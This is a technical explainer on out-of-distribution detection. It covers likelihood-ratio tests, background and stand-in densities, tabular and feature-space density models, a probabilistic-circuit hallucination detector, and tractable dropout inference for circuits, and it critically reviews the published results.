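All of these difficulties come from judging an input by p alone. If the foreign distribution q is known, the best test flags x when p(x)/q(x) is below a threshold, as Neyman and Pearson proved in a 1933 paper.

Flagging an input x adds p(x) to the false-alarm rate and q(x) to the detection rate. Flagging the inputs with the lowest p/q therefore gives the highest detection rate for a given limit on false alarms.

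To prove this, let A be the region where p/q < t, and let B be any other region whose false-alarm rate is no higher. After removing the inputs that lie in both, the rest of A has at least as much probability under p as the rest of B. Every input left in A has q > p/t, and every input left in B has q ≤ p/t. The rest of A therefore has at least as much probability under q too, so A detects at least as many foreign inputs as B. This holds at every false-alarm rate, so the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC for that pair of distributions, as Zhang and Wischik (2022) point out in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*.

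The two-pixel circuit gives a small example. Suppose a faulty camera produces 80% of the foreign images, all of them black, and the other 20% are random:

| Image | p | q | p/q |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.456 | 0.05 | 9.1 |
| (0,0) | 0.236 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| (1,0) | 0.164 | 0.05 | 3.3 |
| (0,1) | 0.144 | 0.05 | 2.9 |

A likelihood threshold flags (0,1) first and then (1,0). After flagging both, it detects 10% of the foreign images, with a false-alarm rate of 31%. The ratio test flags the black image first, which detects 85% of the foreign images, with a false-alarm rate of 24%.

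If q is uniform, dividing the likelihood by q doesn't change the ranking, so the likelihood threshold rule is the best test. Zhang and Wischik attribute this reading of the rule to Bishop, and *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) repeats it for language models.

But a distribution that is uniform on one scale is not uniform on another. Thresholding the density of X gives the best test against foreign waits spread evenly over X, while thresholding the density of log X gives the best test against waits spread evenly over log X, where a wait between 0.01 and 0.1 is as common as one between 1 and 10. Two people who use these different scales disagree because they have tacitly chosen different alternatives. Once they agree on an alternative q, the scale no longer matters, because a change of variables multiplies p and q by the same factor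 and leaves their ratio unchanged.

Flagging the inputs with the lowest likelihood is the best test whenever p/q ranks inputs in the same order as p. A uniform q guarantees this but is not necessary. In the example of 3,072 Gaussian pixels, the two orders also match when the foreign noise has double the contrast. When the noise has half the contrast, p/q is lowest where p is highest, so the best test with the same perfect model flags the inputs with the highest likelihood.

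### What a stand-in must get right

In practice nobody knows q, so detectors divide by a stand-in density r. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show why this can help with inversions. The average of the log-ratio over foreign data is

E_q[log p(x)/r(x)] = KL(q ‖ r) − KL(q ‖ p).

The entropy of the foreign data cancels, which leaves a comparison of distances. This comparison favours the detector if p fits the familiar data well and the foreign data are no further from r than the familiar data are.

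A poor stand-in can leave the inversion in place. For example, if r is Gaussian noise at double the contrast and the foreign data are noise at half the contrast, the log-ratio averages 977 nats for familiar inputs and 1,841 nats for foreign ones, so the foreign inputs still score as more familiar. Removing the entropy term does not correct this, because half-contrast noise is much further from r than the familiar data are.

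### A background model trained on corrupted data

*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) constructs a stand-in for the alternative from the training data. Its main application is identifying bacteria from DNA. Ren, Liu and colleagues trained an autoregressive model on 250-letter fragments from ten classes of bacteria and tested it on classes discovered after 2016. The likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.626. It depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a fragment, which varies a great deal between bacteria but is a poor indicator of whether a class is new.

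Their remedy treats each input as having a background part, such as the overall mix of letters, and a semantic part, which is specific to the familiar classes. They train a second model with the same architecture on corrupted copies of the training data. Each letter or pixel value is replaced by a different random one with a small probability μ, usually 0.1 to 0.2. This should destroy the semantic part but leave the background, so that the background cancels in the ratio. An optional penalty on large weights makes the second model even less specific to the familiar classes.

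| Familiar data | Foreign data | Likelihood | Ratio | Ratio with weight penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterial DNA | Newer bacteria | 0.626 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.089 | 0.973 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.095 | 0.931 | 0.930 |

The method implicitly assumes that foreign inputs share the background of familiar ones and differ in content. A familiar garment under a new kind of lighting would fit this assumption poorly. Ren and colleagues also used other foreign data to choose μ and the penalty: NotMNIST letters for the clothing model and greyscale CIFAR-10 images for the photograph model. They report that simulated foreign data can be used instead, but the figures in the table come from detectors tuned with some outside information about foreign inputs.

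Corruption can also change the background it is supposed to preserve. In the 1,000-pixel circuit, where each pixel is white with probability 0.1, flipping a fifth of the pixels raises that probability to 0.26. The all-black image then has a log-ratio of 196 nats, compared with 81 nats for an image with the usual 100 white pixels. Each white pixel lowers both the ratio and the likelihood, so both rank images in the same order. This circuit treats its pixels as independent, so it has no larger structure for the corruption to destroy.

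The Neyman-Pearson result doesn't fully explain the method's success either. An ideal classifier trained to tell clean clothing images from corrupted ones would compute the same ratio. Ren and colleagues trained a classifier on this task, and its AUROC on MNIST was 0.455, worse than chance. Digits resemble neither clean nor corrupted clothing, so both methods must extrapolate, and the density models happen to do it much better. This may not carry over to other data. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) report in *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* that methods trained on perturbed inputs as artificial outliers fail on certain datasets.

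### Compressors and collections of other images

The compression score of Serrà and colleagues is also a likelihood ratio. The compressor serves as the alternative distribution r. It needs no training and in effect gives an image stored in L bits the probability 2⁻ᴸ. Simple images compress well, so r gives them high probability, and using the score amounts to assuming that out-of-distribution images are simple. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends this kind of correction to diffusion models.

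That assumption suits house numbers when the familiar data are photographs, but not the reverse. Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, compared the compressor with models trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, a very broad collection of small pictures. These are the AUROCs when Glow models the familiar data:

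| Trained on | Foreign data | Likelihood | Ratio to PNG | Ratio to broad Glow | Ratio to broad PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.754 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.693 | 0.836 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.573 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The broad Glow does best overall, and it doesn't ruin detection on the pair that had no inversion. The broad PixelCNN++ fits images better than Glow, but detection is far worse when it replaces Glow in the denominator. Schirrmeister and colleagues explain that its advantage over Glow is much larger on CIFAR images than on SVHN, so dividing by its likelihood lowers the scores of the CIFAR images most. When both models in the ratio are PixelCNN++, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN is 0.944. Two models with the same design probably make similar errors,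 which cancel in the ratio.

Using a broad image collection as the alternative means assuming that foreign inputs look like ordinary pictures from the internet. The collection usually also contains some familiar-looking images, but this does little harm in principle, because if r is a mixture of the familiar density p and some other density g, then p/r ranks inputs in the same order as p/g.

The choice of stand-in can determine which foreign data a detector catches. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Class Ratio Estimation*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) replace the density models with a classifier trained to tell familiar images from stand-in images. With equal numbers of both, the classifier's odds estimate p/r. They tried two sets of stand-in images. One consisted of enlarged crops of the training images, which keep the local texture but lose the larger structure, and the other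 was 80 Million Tiny Images.

| Trained on | Foreign data | AUROC with crops | AUROC with broad collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.980 | 0.982 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.370 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.583 | 0.965 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.982 | 0.879 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.950 | 0.838 |

The crops and the broad collection look equally good as stand-ins when CIFAR-10 is tested against SVHN, but their results differ on LSUN. There, the crops make the detector worse than chance when the familiar data are CIFAR-10, but they work better than the broad collection when the familiar data are CIFAR-100.

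Predictive entropy also has an implied alternative. Zhang and Wischik show that flagging high entropy H(x) is equivalent to a ratio test with r(x) proportional to e^{H(x)} p(x). Under this alternative, foreign inputs are distributed like familiar ones, with extra weight on the ambiguous ones. With ten classes, H is at most log 10, so r never differs from p by more than a factor of ten in either direction. This describes a digit that could be a two or a seven well, but not an image of a sandal.

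### A ratio of two circuits

A detector can compute the likelihood ratio exactly with two circuits, one for the familiar data and one for the stand-in. It evaluates both at x and subtracts one log-likelihood from the other. The circuits can split their variables differently because the calculation never multiplies the two circuits together. With VAEs, the difference between two lower bounds on the log-likelihood may be above or below the true log-ratio.

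The two circuits also fit under a single sum node, with weights 1 − π and π, where π is the expected share of foreign inputs. The result is one larger circuit, in effect a classifier with the missing "none of these" class. The probability that an input is foreign is

P(OOD | x) = π r(x) / (π r(x) + (1 − π) p(x)).

This probability rises as p/r falls, so a threshold on it is a ratio test.

Exact marginals make the ratio more useful when pixels are missing. Unlike a likelihood, P(OOD | x) has the same meaning however many pixels are present. In the faulty camera example, with the foreign distribution as r and one image in ten foreign, an all-black image is foreign with probability 0.29. If only the first pixel is available and it is black, the probability is 0.90 × 0.1 / (0.90 × 0.1 + 0.38 × 0.9), or 0.21. With less evidence, the probability is closer to the prior of 0.1.

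We can't tell from the experiments with Glow, PixelCNN++ and classifiers how well two circuits would separate real images. The mismatch between Glow and PixelCNN++ is a reason to give both circuits the same graph and training procedure. Even then, the ratio can reflect only differences that the circuits have learned.

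## Pixels, tables and learned features

Nearly all the inversions described so far come from models of pixels. Researchers also fit density models to table rows and to the features that a neural network computes from an image or a text. The same likelihood threshold rule gives very different results on these three kinds of data.

### Tables

A table has one row per case, such as a patient or a payment, and one column per measurement. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) tested the rule on all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a public collection for anomaly detection, in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* The normal rows are the ID data here, and the anomalies are the OOD data. For each dataset, they trained a flow on half the normal rows and tested it on the other half and all the anomalies.

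Their flow was NICE, an early design in which the correction for stretching is the same for every input. They compared its likelihood with 13 other detectors, six of them simple and seven based on neural networks. These are the four best by mean AUROC:

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean rank out of 14 | Datasets where it ranked ninth or lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICE likelihood | 0.8575 | 3.7 | 6% |
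| DRL (neural network) | 0.8363 | 5.0 | 9% |
| ICL (neural network) | 0.8208 | 5.7 | 26% |
| Local outlier factor (compares a row with its neighbours) | 0.8169 | 6.1 | 26% |

The flow's lead over DRL is fairly small and depends on tuning. Kim and colleagues gave each method a single setting, the one with the highest mean AUROC on these same 47 datasets. Choosing that setting requires labelled anomalies. When they instead gave each neural method its best setting on every dataset, DRL gained 0.023 and the flow gained 0.012, cutting the lead from 0.021 to about 0.010. Two refinements meant to help, the more flexible flow RealNVP and the typicality test, did worse than NICE on every average measure.

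A plain likelihood threshold is at least competitive with specialised detectors on tabular data, but not on photographs. Inversion (an AUROC below 0.5) occurred on only one of the 47 datasets, yeast (0.465). The AUROC was below 0.6 on four others.

### What counts as a failure

Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier looked at two tabular datasets and found that the likelihoods of normal and anomalous rows overlapped heavily. Kim and colleagues reply that overlap alone proves little, because some anomalies are hard for any detector. They call a result "counterintuitive" only if the likelihood fails relative to its rivals, which requires two conditions:

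1. The share of rival detectors with a higher AUROC than the likelihood is above a limit β.
2. The smallest lead among those better rivals is above a limit γ.

Glow's inversion on CIFAR-10 and SVHN clearly qualifies, because other detectors exceed 0.9 on that pair. For the tabular datasets, Kim and colleagues tried β from 8/13 to 12/13 and γ from 0.3 to 0.6, and no dataset met both conditions.

That search could not have found any cases, because the largest lead of any rival on any of the 47 datasets was 0.166, below the limit of 0.3. Kim and colleagues also lowered γ to 0.002 and still found no cases, but the second condition depends only on the smallest lead. If twelve rivals beat the flow by a wide margin and a thirteenth beats it by 0.001, the result does not count as counterintuitive.

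On the yeast dataset, the verdict depends on which rivals are included. Seven of the 13 did better than the flow, and the best reached 0.632. But one of the seven led by only 0.0002, so the second condition is not met. If we keep only the five rivals that did no worse than chance, all five lead the flow by more than 0.03, so with γ = 0.03 the same likelihoods on the same rows count as a counterintuitive failure. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the verdict can depend on the rivals. They repeated the search with only the simple detectors and with only the neural ones, but again with γ at 0.3 or more.

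The definition is a reasonable way to check whether a different detector would have done much better. An operator can't use it to check whether the likelihood works, because a detector that ranks anomalies the wrong way round is useless even if the alternatives are no better. The count of one inversion in 47 datasets is stronger evidence for the threshold rule, and it doesn't depend on the definition.

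### Why tables differ from photographs

Kim and colleagues' first explanation is dimension. Most ADBench tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. They assume a perfect model of independent features, each of which meets the entropy condition for inversion. As features are added, the average log-likelihood advantage of the out-of-distribution data then grows faster than the spread of the log-likelihoods, so the AUROC falls towards zero.

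This explains why inversions on images are so extreme. It explains less well why tables hardly ever show one, because the theorem assumes that the foreign data are the kind that cause inversion. In the example of Gaussian noise at half the contrast, the AUROC is about 0.08 with five values per input and below 0.01 with 20, so an ordinary table would not be narrow enough to prevent inversion.

Their experiments on images point the same way. They reduced each image to a smaller number of roughly independent components and trained RealNVP on those:

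| Trained on | Foreign data | AUROC with 1,024 components | AUROC with 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.349 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.852 |

The inversions become milder with fewer dimensions, as the theorem predicts, but all three remain at 30 components, which is about the number of columns in a typical table. InternetAds, the widest table in ADBench, has 1,555 columns, and the flow did better using all of them (0.875) than after any of the reductions Kim and colleagues tried.

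Their other explanation is correlation between features. They estimate a dataset's intrinsic dimension and divide it by the number of columns. The ratio is 0.004 for CIFAR-10, 0.002 for SVHN, and between 0.39 and 0.81 for four tables they list. The low ratios for images fit the finding that flows learn mostly from neighbouring pixels. The evidence within tables is weaker. Of the 28 datasets where the flow did not rank in the top two, 82% had a ratio below 0.5, but that means little without the corresponding percentage for the other 19.

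A simpler explanation may be that anomalies in tables tend to be more varied than normal rows, so that the entropy difference helps the detector. One of Kim and colleagues' smaller tests fits this. They made four kinds of artificial anomaly from a table of satellite measurements:

- rows with five times the normal covariance
- rows scattered evenly over slightly more than the normal range
- rows whose columns no longer depend on one another
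- a cluster of rows moved far away from the normal ones

The first three kinds are more varied than the normal rows, and the last is about as varied but far from them. The entropy formula predicts that the likelihood will detect all four, and its AUROC was at least 0.99 on each. It is hard to check whether the real anomalies in ADBench are like this, because entropy is difficult to estimate. But a broken sensor that reports the average value in every column, for example, would produce rows of very high likelihood, and the rule would accept them just as it accepts black frames from a broken camera.

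The result is encouraging for circuits, but none of the 14 detectors was a sum-product network. Bhumika K and colleagues have tried probabilistic circuits on tabular classes.

### Densities over image features

ADBench also contains ten datasets of features that neural networks computed from images and texts. The flow outperformed six neural detectors on nine of them, but the dataset mattered far more than the detector. All seven detectors had AUROCs between 0.84 and 0.95 on features of CIFAR-10 images, and between 0.52 and 0.59 on features of SVHN images.

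The network that computes the features, called an encoder, turns an image x into a vector z of several hundred numbers or more, usually the values just before a classifier's final layer. The detector fits a density p(z) to the features of the training images and flags an image if log p(z) is low. This score can rank images differently from the input likelihood p(x), because even an invertible change of coordinates can reorder densities. An encoder also discards information, so two images with the same features get the same score, however different their pixels are.

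Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fitted a diffusion model to the features of a ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier. They computed log p(z) by integrating a differential equation that maps each feature vector to a point under a Gaussian, which gives a likelihood that is exact up to numerical error. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the AUROC was 0.933 against SVHN and 0.865 against CIFAR-100. Pixel models show a severe inversion on SVHN and do little better than chance on CIFAR-100.

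For a more direct comparison, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, trained one diffusion model on CIFAR-10's pixels and another on ResNet-18 features of the same images. The pixel model assigned higher likelihoods to SVHN than to CIFAR-10, and the feature model reversed that order.

Järve and colleagues ran their detector on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark that sorts foreign datasets into near and far ones. They also fitted simpler density models to the same features. The table adds a nearest-neighbour detector, which scores an image by its distance to the closest training features:

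| Trained on | Foreign data | Diffusion likelihood | Single Gaussian | Mixture of Gaussians | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | near | 0.873 | 0.692 | 0.629 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 0.917 | 0.754 | 0.648 | 0.930 |
| CIFAR-100 | near | 0.762 | 0.705 | 0.636 | 0.802 |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 0.794 | 0.672 | 0.751 | 0.824 |
| ImageNet-200 | near | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.649 | 0.816 |
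| ImageNet-200 | far | 0.638 | 0.772 | 0.658 | 0.932 |

On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the diffusion likelihood was barely better than chance at detecting near out-of-distribution data. Järve and colleagues suspect that their model was too small for so many classes. The features were adequate, since the nearest-neighbour detector did well with them.

Two of these density models are small circuits. The single Gaussian treats the features as independent, so it is one product node, and the mixture adds a sum node. A mixture can represent any single Gaussian, so it should fit the training features at least as well, but it detects out-of-distribution data worse in five of the six rows. Järve and colleagues conclude that better density estimators are better detectors, except on ImageNet-200, but the mixture looks like another exception.

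The diffusion model's exact likelihood, like a flow's, combines a Gaussian density with a correction for how the model stretches space. Removing the correction raised the AUROC in four of the six rows, for example from 0.638 to 0.711 for far out-of-distribution data on ImageNet-200, although the resulting score is no longer a likelihood.

### How much of the gain comes from the encoder

Ding and colleagues kept the density model the same and changed the encoder. The familiar data were ImageNet-1K, the usual thousand-class version of ImageNet, and the AUROCs are averages over four foreign datasets:

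| Encoder | How it was trained | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | To fill in hidden parts of images, without labels | 0.638 | 0.666 |
| DINO | To match different views of an image, without labels | 0.872 | 0.873 |
| DINOv2 | Without labels, on a far larger collection | 0.932 | 0.931 |
| ViT | To classify labelled images | 0.952 | 0.925 |
| ResNet-50d | To classify labelled images | 0.832 | 0.897 |

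Changing the encoder shifts the likelihood's AUROC by as much as 0.31, while replacing the likelihood with nearest neighbours changes AUROC by less than 0.07. Ding and colleagues also note that, for encoders trained without labels, the choice of encoder matters more than the detection method.

MAE, DINO and ViT have the same architecture and produce 768 features each, so the number of dimensions can't explain why their results differ so much. The difference probably comes from what each encoder was trained to do. MAE is trained to reconstruct pixels, which favors keeping the low-level detail that misleads pixel models. Inversion can still occur with learned features. With MAE, the likelihood's AUROC was 0.414 on iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs.

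A medical test showed the same pattern. Ding and colleagues trained the density model on features of healthy tissue and treated images with tumours as out-of-distribution. The AUROC was 0.894 with an encoder trained on tissue images and 0.613 with DINO, which was trained on ordinary photographs. Nearest neighbours scored 0.884 and 0.608 with the same two encoders.

Most of the improvement over pixels therefore seems to come from the encoder, but the density model still matters once the encoder is fixed. In Järve and colleagues' tests with CIFAR-10 and near out-of-distribution data, the AUROC ranged from 0.60 for a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of probability on every training point, to 0.87 for the diffusion model. Ding and colleagues trained many diffusion models on DINOv2 features, and the models that assigned higher likelihoods to held-out in-distribution features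 also detected out-of-distribution images better. Zhang and colleagues had found that this relationship does not always hold for pixels.

Some encoders also draw on outside data. The ViT was trained on ImageNet-21K, which has many more categories than ImageNet-1K, so it may already have learned to recognise some of the foreign images. This can't fully explain the encoders' scores, because DINO was trained only on ImageNet-1K, without labels, and still reached 0.872.

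A circuit over an encoder's features can handle a missing feature exactly, but it can't handle a missing pixel, because every feature may depend on every pixel. In *Tractable Representation Learning with Probabilistic Circuits*, Braun, Sidheekh and colleagues (2025) address this with a circuit that models the data and the features jointly, so it can infer the features from whichever pixels are present. They name OOD detection as a promising direction for this approach.

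### A circuit over a language model's hidden states

Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as an Anomaly*, put a circuit on top of learned features to catch hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by a language model. Their detector, PCNET, works in three steps:

1. Take the language model's final hidden state at the last token, a vector of up to about 4,000 numbers.
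2. Compress it to 128 numbers, z, with a small neural network.
3. Compute −log C(z), where C is the value at the circuit's root, and flag a hallucination if the result is too high.

They tested it on four language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and report AUROCs of up to 99%. These are the averages over three runs:

| Language model | CoQA | SQuAD 2.0 | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
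| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.75 |

CoQA and SQuAD ask about a given passage, TriviaQA asks for general knowledge, and TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions.

These are the best detection results for any circuit discussed so far, but they say little about likelihood thresholds, because PCNET learns from labelled hallucinations. Nielsen and colleagues train the compressing network and the circuit together on 250 factual states z⁺ and 250 hallucinated states z⁻, and minimise

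0.8 · E[−log C(z⁺)] + 0.2 · E[max(0, 5 + log C(z⁻) − log C(z⁺))].

The first term of the training objective is ordinary maximum likelihood on the factual states. The second is a penalty that disappears only when the hallucinated state scores at least 5 nats below the factual one. Low scores for hallucinations are thus part of the objective, as they would be for a classifier. When Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow in a similar way, the benefit did not carry over to a new out-of-distribution dataset. HaloScope, the strongest competing method in Nielsen and colleagues' comparison, learns from unlabelled answers, so it had less information to learn from.

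The root value is also not a likelihood. Each leaf multiplies its log-density by a learned gate between 0 and 1, which raises the density to that power, so the result no longer integrates to one. For example, a standard Gaussian raised to the power ½ integrates to 2.24, and a product of 128 such leaves integrates to about 10⁴⁵. Nielsen and colleagues call the root unnormalised but also describe the score as an exact negative log-likelihood.

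A constant factor would not change the ranking of inputs, but the gates also change what the circuit learns. A gate of 0.1 turns a feature's log-density of −3 into a contribution of −0.3, so training can raise the score of factual states by shrinking the gates on features that fit badly. Because the circuit is not normalised, raising these scores does not require taking probability from other inputs, so the labelled penalty is the main reason for hallucinated states to score low.

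Training the compressing network together with the circuit causes a related problem, even without gates. If the network shrinks all 128 features by a factor of ten and the leaves shrink to match, every log-density rises by 128 × log 10, or about 295 nats, although the features contain the same information. Maximum-likelihood training therefore favors shrinking the features. The image studies fixed the encoder before fitting the density model, so fitting could not raise the likelihood this way.

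The circuit's structure may not contribute much either. Nielsen and colleagues describe one leaf per feature. If a smooth and decomposable circuit has only one leaf per feature, all the children of a sum node compute the same product of leaves, so averaging them changes nothing. The circuit then treats the 128 features as independent, and the compressing network has to capture any dependencies in the data.

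The cutoff also depends on labels, because Nielsen and colleagues choose the one with the highest F1 score on labelled validation data. F1 combines precision and detection rate. The choice of cutoff doesn't affect the AUROCs.

Some of the hallucinations were probably easy to spot. In the paper's examples from TriviaQA, "PARIS" is the false answer to a question about Henry VIII's second wife, and "Jonathan Swift" is the false answer to a question about what people with thalassophobia fear. These look like answers to other questions. The false answers in TruthfulQA are things that people believe, so they are closer to the errors that a user would fail to notice. The AUROC on TruthfulQA was between 0.66 and 0.81.

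## Parameter uncertainty: the SVHN experiment and dropout inference

The scores discussed so far treat a circuit's weights as known exactly. Training estimates them from a finite number of examples, and the estimates may be far off where examples were scarce. This uncertainty about the parameters is called epistemic uncertainty, and more data would reduce it. In *Probabilistic Circuits That Know What They Don't Know*, Ventola and colleagues argue that circuits fail to recognise out-of-distribution data because they ignore this uncertainty. They demonstrate the failure in an experiment and propose a method called tractable dropout inference (TDI) to fix it.

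### A classifier trained on house numbers

Ventola and colleagues trained a RAT-SPN to classify the ten digits in SVHN. They then gave it held-out SVHN images and images from CIFAR-100, CINIC and LSUN, and flagged an image if its predictive entropy was above a threshold. They computed this entropy from p(y|x), not p(x).

With the threshold set to accept 95% of the SVHN images, the circuit flagged only 24% of the LSUN images. The best compromise between the two kinds of error came at a very low threshold, 0.05, where the circuit wrongly flagged 28.7% of SVHN and missed 21.8% of LSUN. With TDI, a threshold of 0.6 reduced these errors to 13.2% and 10.2%:

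| Detector | Threshold | False-alarm rate on SVHN | Detection rate on LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | set to accept 95% of SVHN | 5% | 24% |
| Circuit | 0.05 | 28.7% | 78.2% |
| Circuit with TDI | 0.6 | 13.2% | 89.8% |

By these figures, the plain circuit is a poor detector, which refutes the general belief that exact inference makes a circuit's uncertainty trustworthy. Its entropy still tends to be higher on out-of-distribution inputs than on in-distribution ones. Joining the plain circuit's two ROC points with straight lines gives an AUROC of roughly 0.76, while TDI's single point gives roughly 0.88. At a false-alarm rate of 13.2%, the same lines put the plain circuit's detection rate at about 43%, less than half of TDI's.

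The paper's headline figures make the difference look larger. They are areas under the curve that plots the detection rate, which the paper calls "OOD precision", against the threshold. The authors' conference talk adds a third row for Monte Carlo dropout, a slower method that evaluates the circuit 100 times with random edges missing:

| Detector | CIFAR-100 | CINIC | LSUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 29.3 | 29.9 | 30.3 |
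| Circuit with TDI | 64.6 | 66.1 | 81.8 |
| Circuit with Monte Carlo dropout | 68.5 | 70.0 | 84.9 |

With thresholds from 0 to 1, this area is the average score of the foreign images, counting any score above 1 as 1. It is not an AUROC, so 30 does not mean worse than chance. Suppose three foreign images have entropies of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The detector flags all three at thresholds below 0.2, two between 0.2 and 0.5, and one between 0.5 and 0.8, so the area is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.5, their average entropy. The SVHN images don't affect the area, so a useless detector that gave every image a score of 1, SVHN or foreign, would get the full 100.

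The table shows that TDI greatly raises the entropy of out-of-distribution images, but only the error rates at particular thresholds show that it raises the entropy of SVHN images less.

### No test of the input likelihood

The paper reports no results for p(x), so the experiment is not evidence of likelihood inversion. The histograms in its appendix show only the predictive entropy and the uncertainty in the class probabilities, and its discussion of limitations leaves TDI's performance on density estimation tasks for later work.

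The circuit's training also matters. The appendix sets λ in the RAT-SPN training objective to 1, which leaves only the cross-entropy, so training does not fit p(x) to the density of house-number images.

λ = 1 probably means pure cross-entropy training, because the appendix says that the aim was to test circuits as "probabilistic discriminators" and the talk says that the failure occurs in a "discriminative setting". However, the same passage of the appendix describes λ = 1 as maximising the likelihood under the root for the observed label, which would be generative training.

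This doesn't affect one earlier claim. In the introduction to the conference version of the RAT-SPN paper, Peharz and colleagues write that generatively trained circuits do not fail certain image tests that VAEs, flows and autoregressive models consistently fail. That claim, like their early test on MNIST, is about p(x), so a classifier's entropy can't refute it.

### How a circuit becomes confident about a foreign input

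A circuit can be certain of the class and still give the input a tiny likelihood. Suppose there is one variable and two equally common classes, each with a Gaussian leaf of variance 1. The mean is 0 for class A and 1 for class B. The log of the ratio between the two class likelihoods is then

log p(x|B) − log p(x|A) = x − 0.5.

At x = 0.5, halfway between the means, the classes are equally probable and the entropy is at its maximum. At x = 10 the difference is 9.5 nats, so class B has a probability of 0.9999 and the entropy is below 0.001 nats. An entropy threshold would accept this input, but the density there is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹, so a likelihood threshold would flag it.

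The prediction becomes more certain as the input moves further from both classes. Small differences of this kind add up over 3,072 pixel values, so the log-likelihood at one class root can easily be many nats higher than at the others, even for an image that resembles none of the digits.

### Dropping edges at random

TDI keeps the trained weights and calculates how much the circuit's output would vary if some of them were missing. The idea comes from dropout, a standard training technique that switches off a random selection of a neural network's units at each step. Monte Carlo dropout continues to do this after training. It runs the network many times on the same input, using the average output as the prediction and the variance as a measure of uncertainty.

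A sum node in a circuit is a mixture, so it can be thought of as choosing one child at random according to its weights. Dropout removes some of the children during training, which Peharz and colleagues describe as injecting artificial information that the choice must be among the remaining children.

Ventola and colleagues multiply each edge below a sum node by a random variable δ, which is 1 with probability q and 0 with probability p = 1 − q. A sum node with weights wᵢ and children Nᵢ then has the value

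S = Σ δᵢ wᵢ Nᵢ.

The dropout probability p was 0.1 for SVHN and 0.2 for MNIST. TDI computes the mean and variance of every node in one pass from the leaves to the root, instead of sampling values of δ. It uses a different rule for each kind of node.

A leaf has no edges to drop, so its mean is its ordinary value and its variance is zero. A user could instead set a positive variance, for example to account for a noisy sensor, but the experiments did not use this option.

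A sum node has mean and variance

E[S] = q Σ wᵢ E[Nᵢ],

Var[S] = q Σ wᵢ² (Var[Nᵢ] + p E[Nᵢ]²) + q² Σ wᵢ wⱼ Cov[Nᵢ, Nⱼ],

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different children. The term with Var[Nᵢ] passes on the variation from lower down, and the term with p E[Nᵢ]² adds the variation from dropping this node's own edges.

A product node in a decomposable circuit has children with separate scopes, which makes them independent. Its mean is the product of their means, and its variance is

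Var[P] = Π (Var[Nᵢ] + E[Nᵢ]²) − Π E[Nᵢ]².

The two-pixel circuit from the earlier examples needs only one sum. For the image (1,1), the two products have values 0.72 and 0.06 and weights 0.6 and 0.4, so they contribute 0.432 and 0.024 to the likelihood of 0.456. With q = 0.9, the mean is 0.9 × 0.456 = 0.410. The leaves don't vary, and neither do the products, so all the variance comes from the two edges at the root:

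Var[S] = 0.9 × 0.1 × (0.432² + 0.024²) = 0.0168.

The standard deviation is 0.130, or 32% of the mean. Listing the cases gives the same mean. Both edges survive with probability 0.81, only the first with 0.09, only the second with 0.09, and neither with 0.01. The average of the four resulting values, weighted by these probabilities, is 0.410.

### The covariance problem

The covariance terms vanish in this example but not in most circuits, because two product nodes may share a child further down the graph and so rise and fall together. For two sum nodes, the covariance is a weighted sum of the covariances between their children. For two product nodes, it contains the expected value of a product of many nodes that may not be independent, and no general formula simplifies this.

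Ventola and colleagues offer three ways round the problem. The first is to use what one knows about the graph. In a tree, different branches share nothing, so the covariances are zero. In a RAT-SPN, every product multiplies one node from a left half of the variables by one from the right half, and the halves are independent. For products L × R and L′ × R′, this gives

Cov = Cov[L, L′] E[R] E[R′] + Cov[R, R′] E[L] E[L′] + Cov[L, L′] Cov[R, R′].

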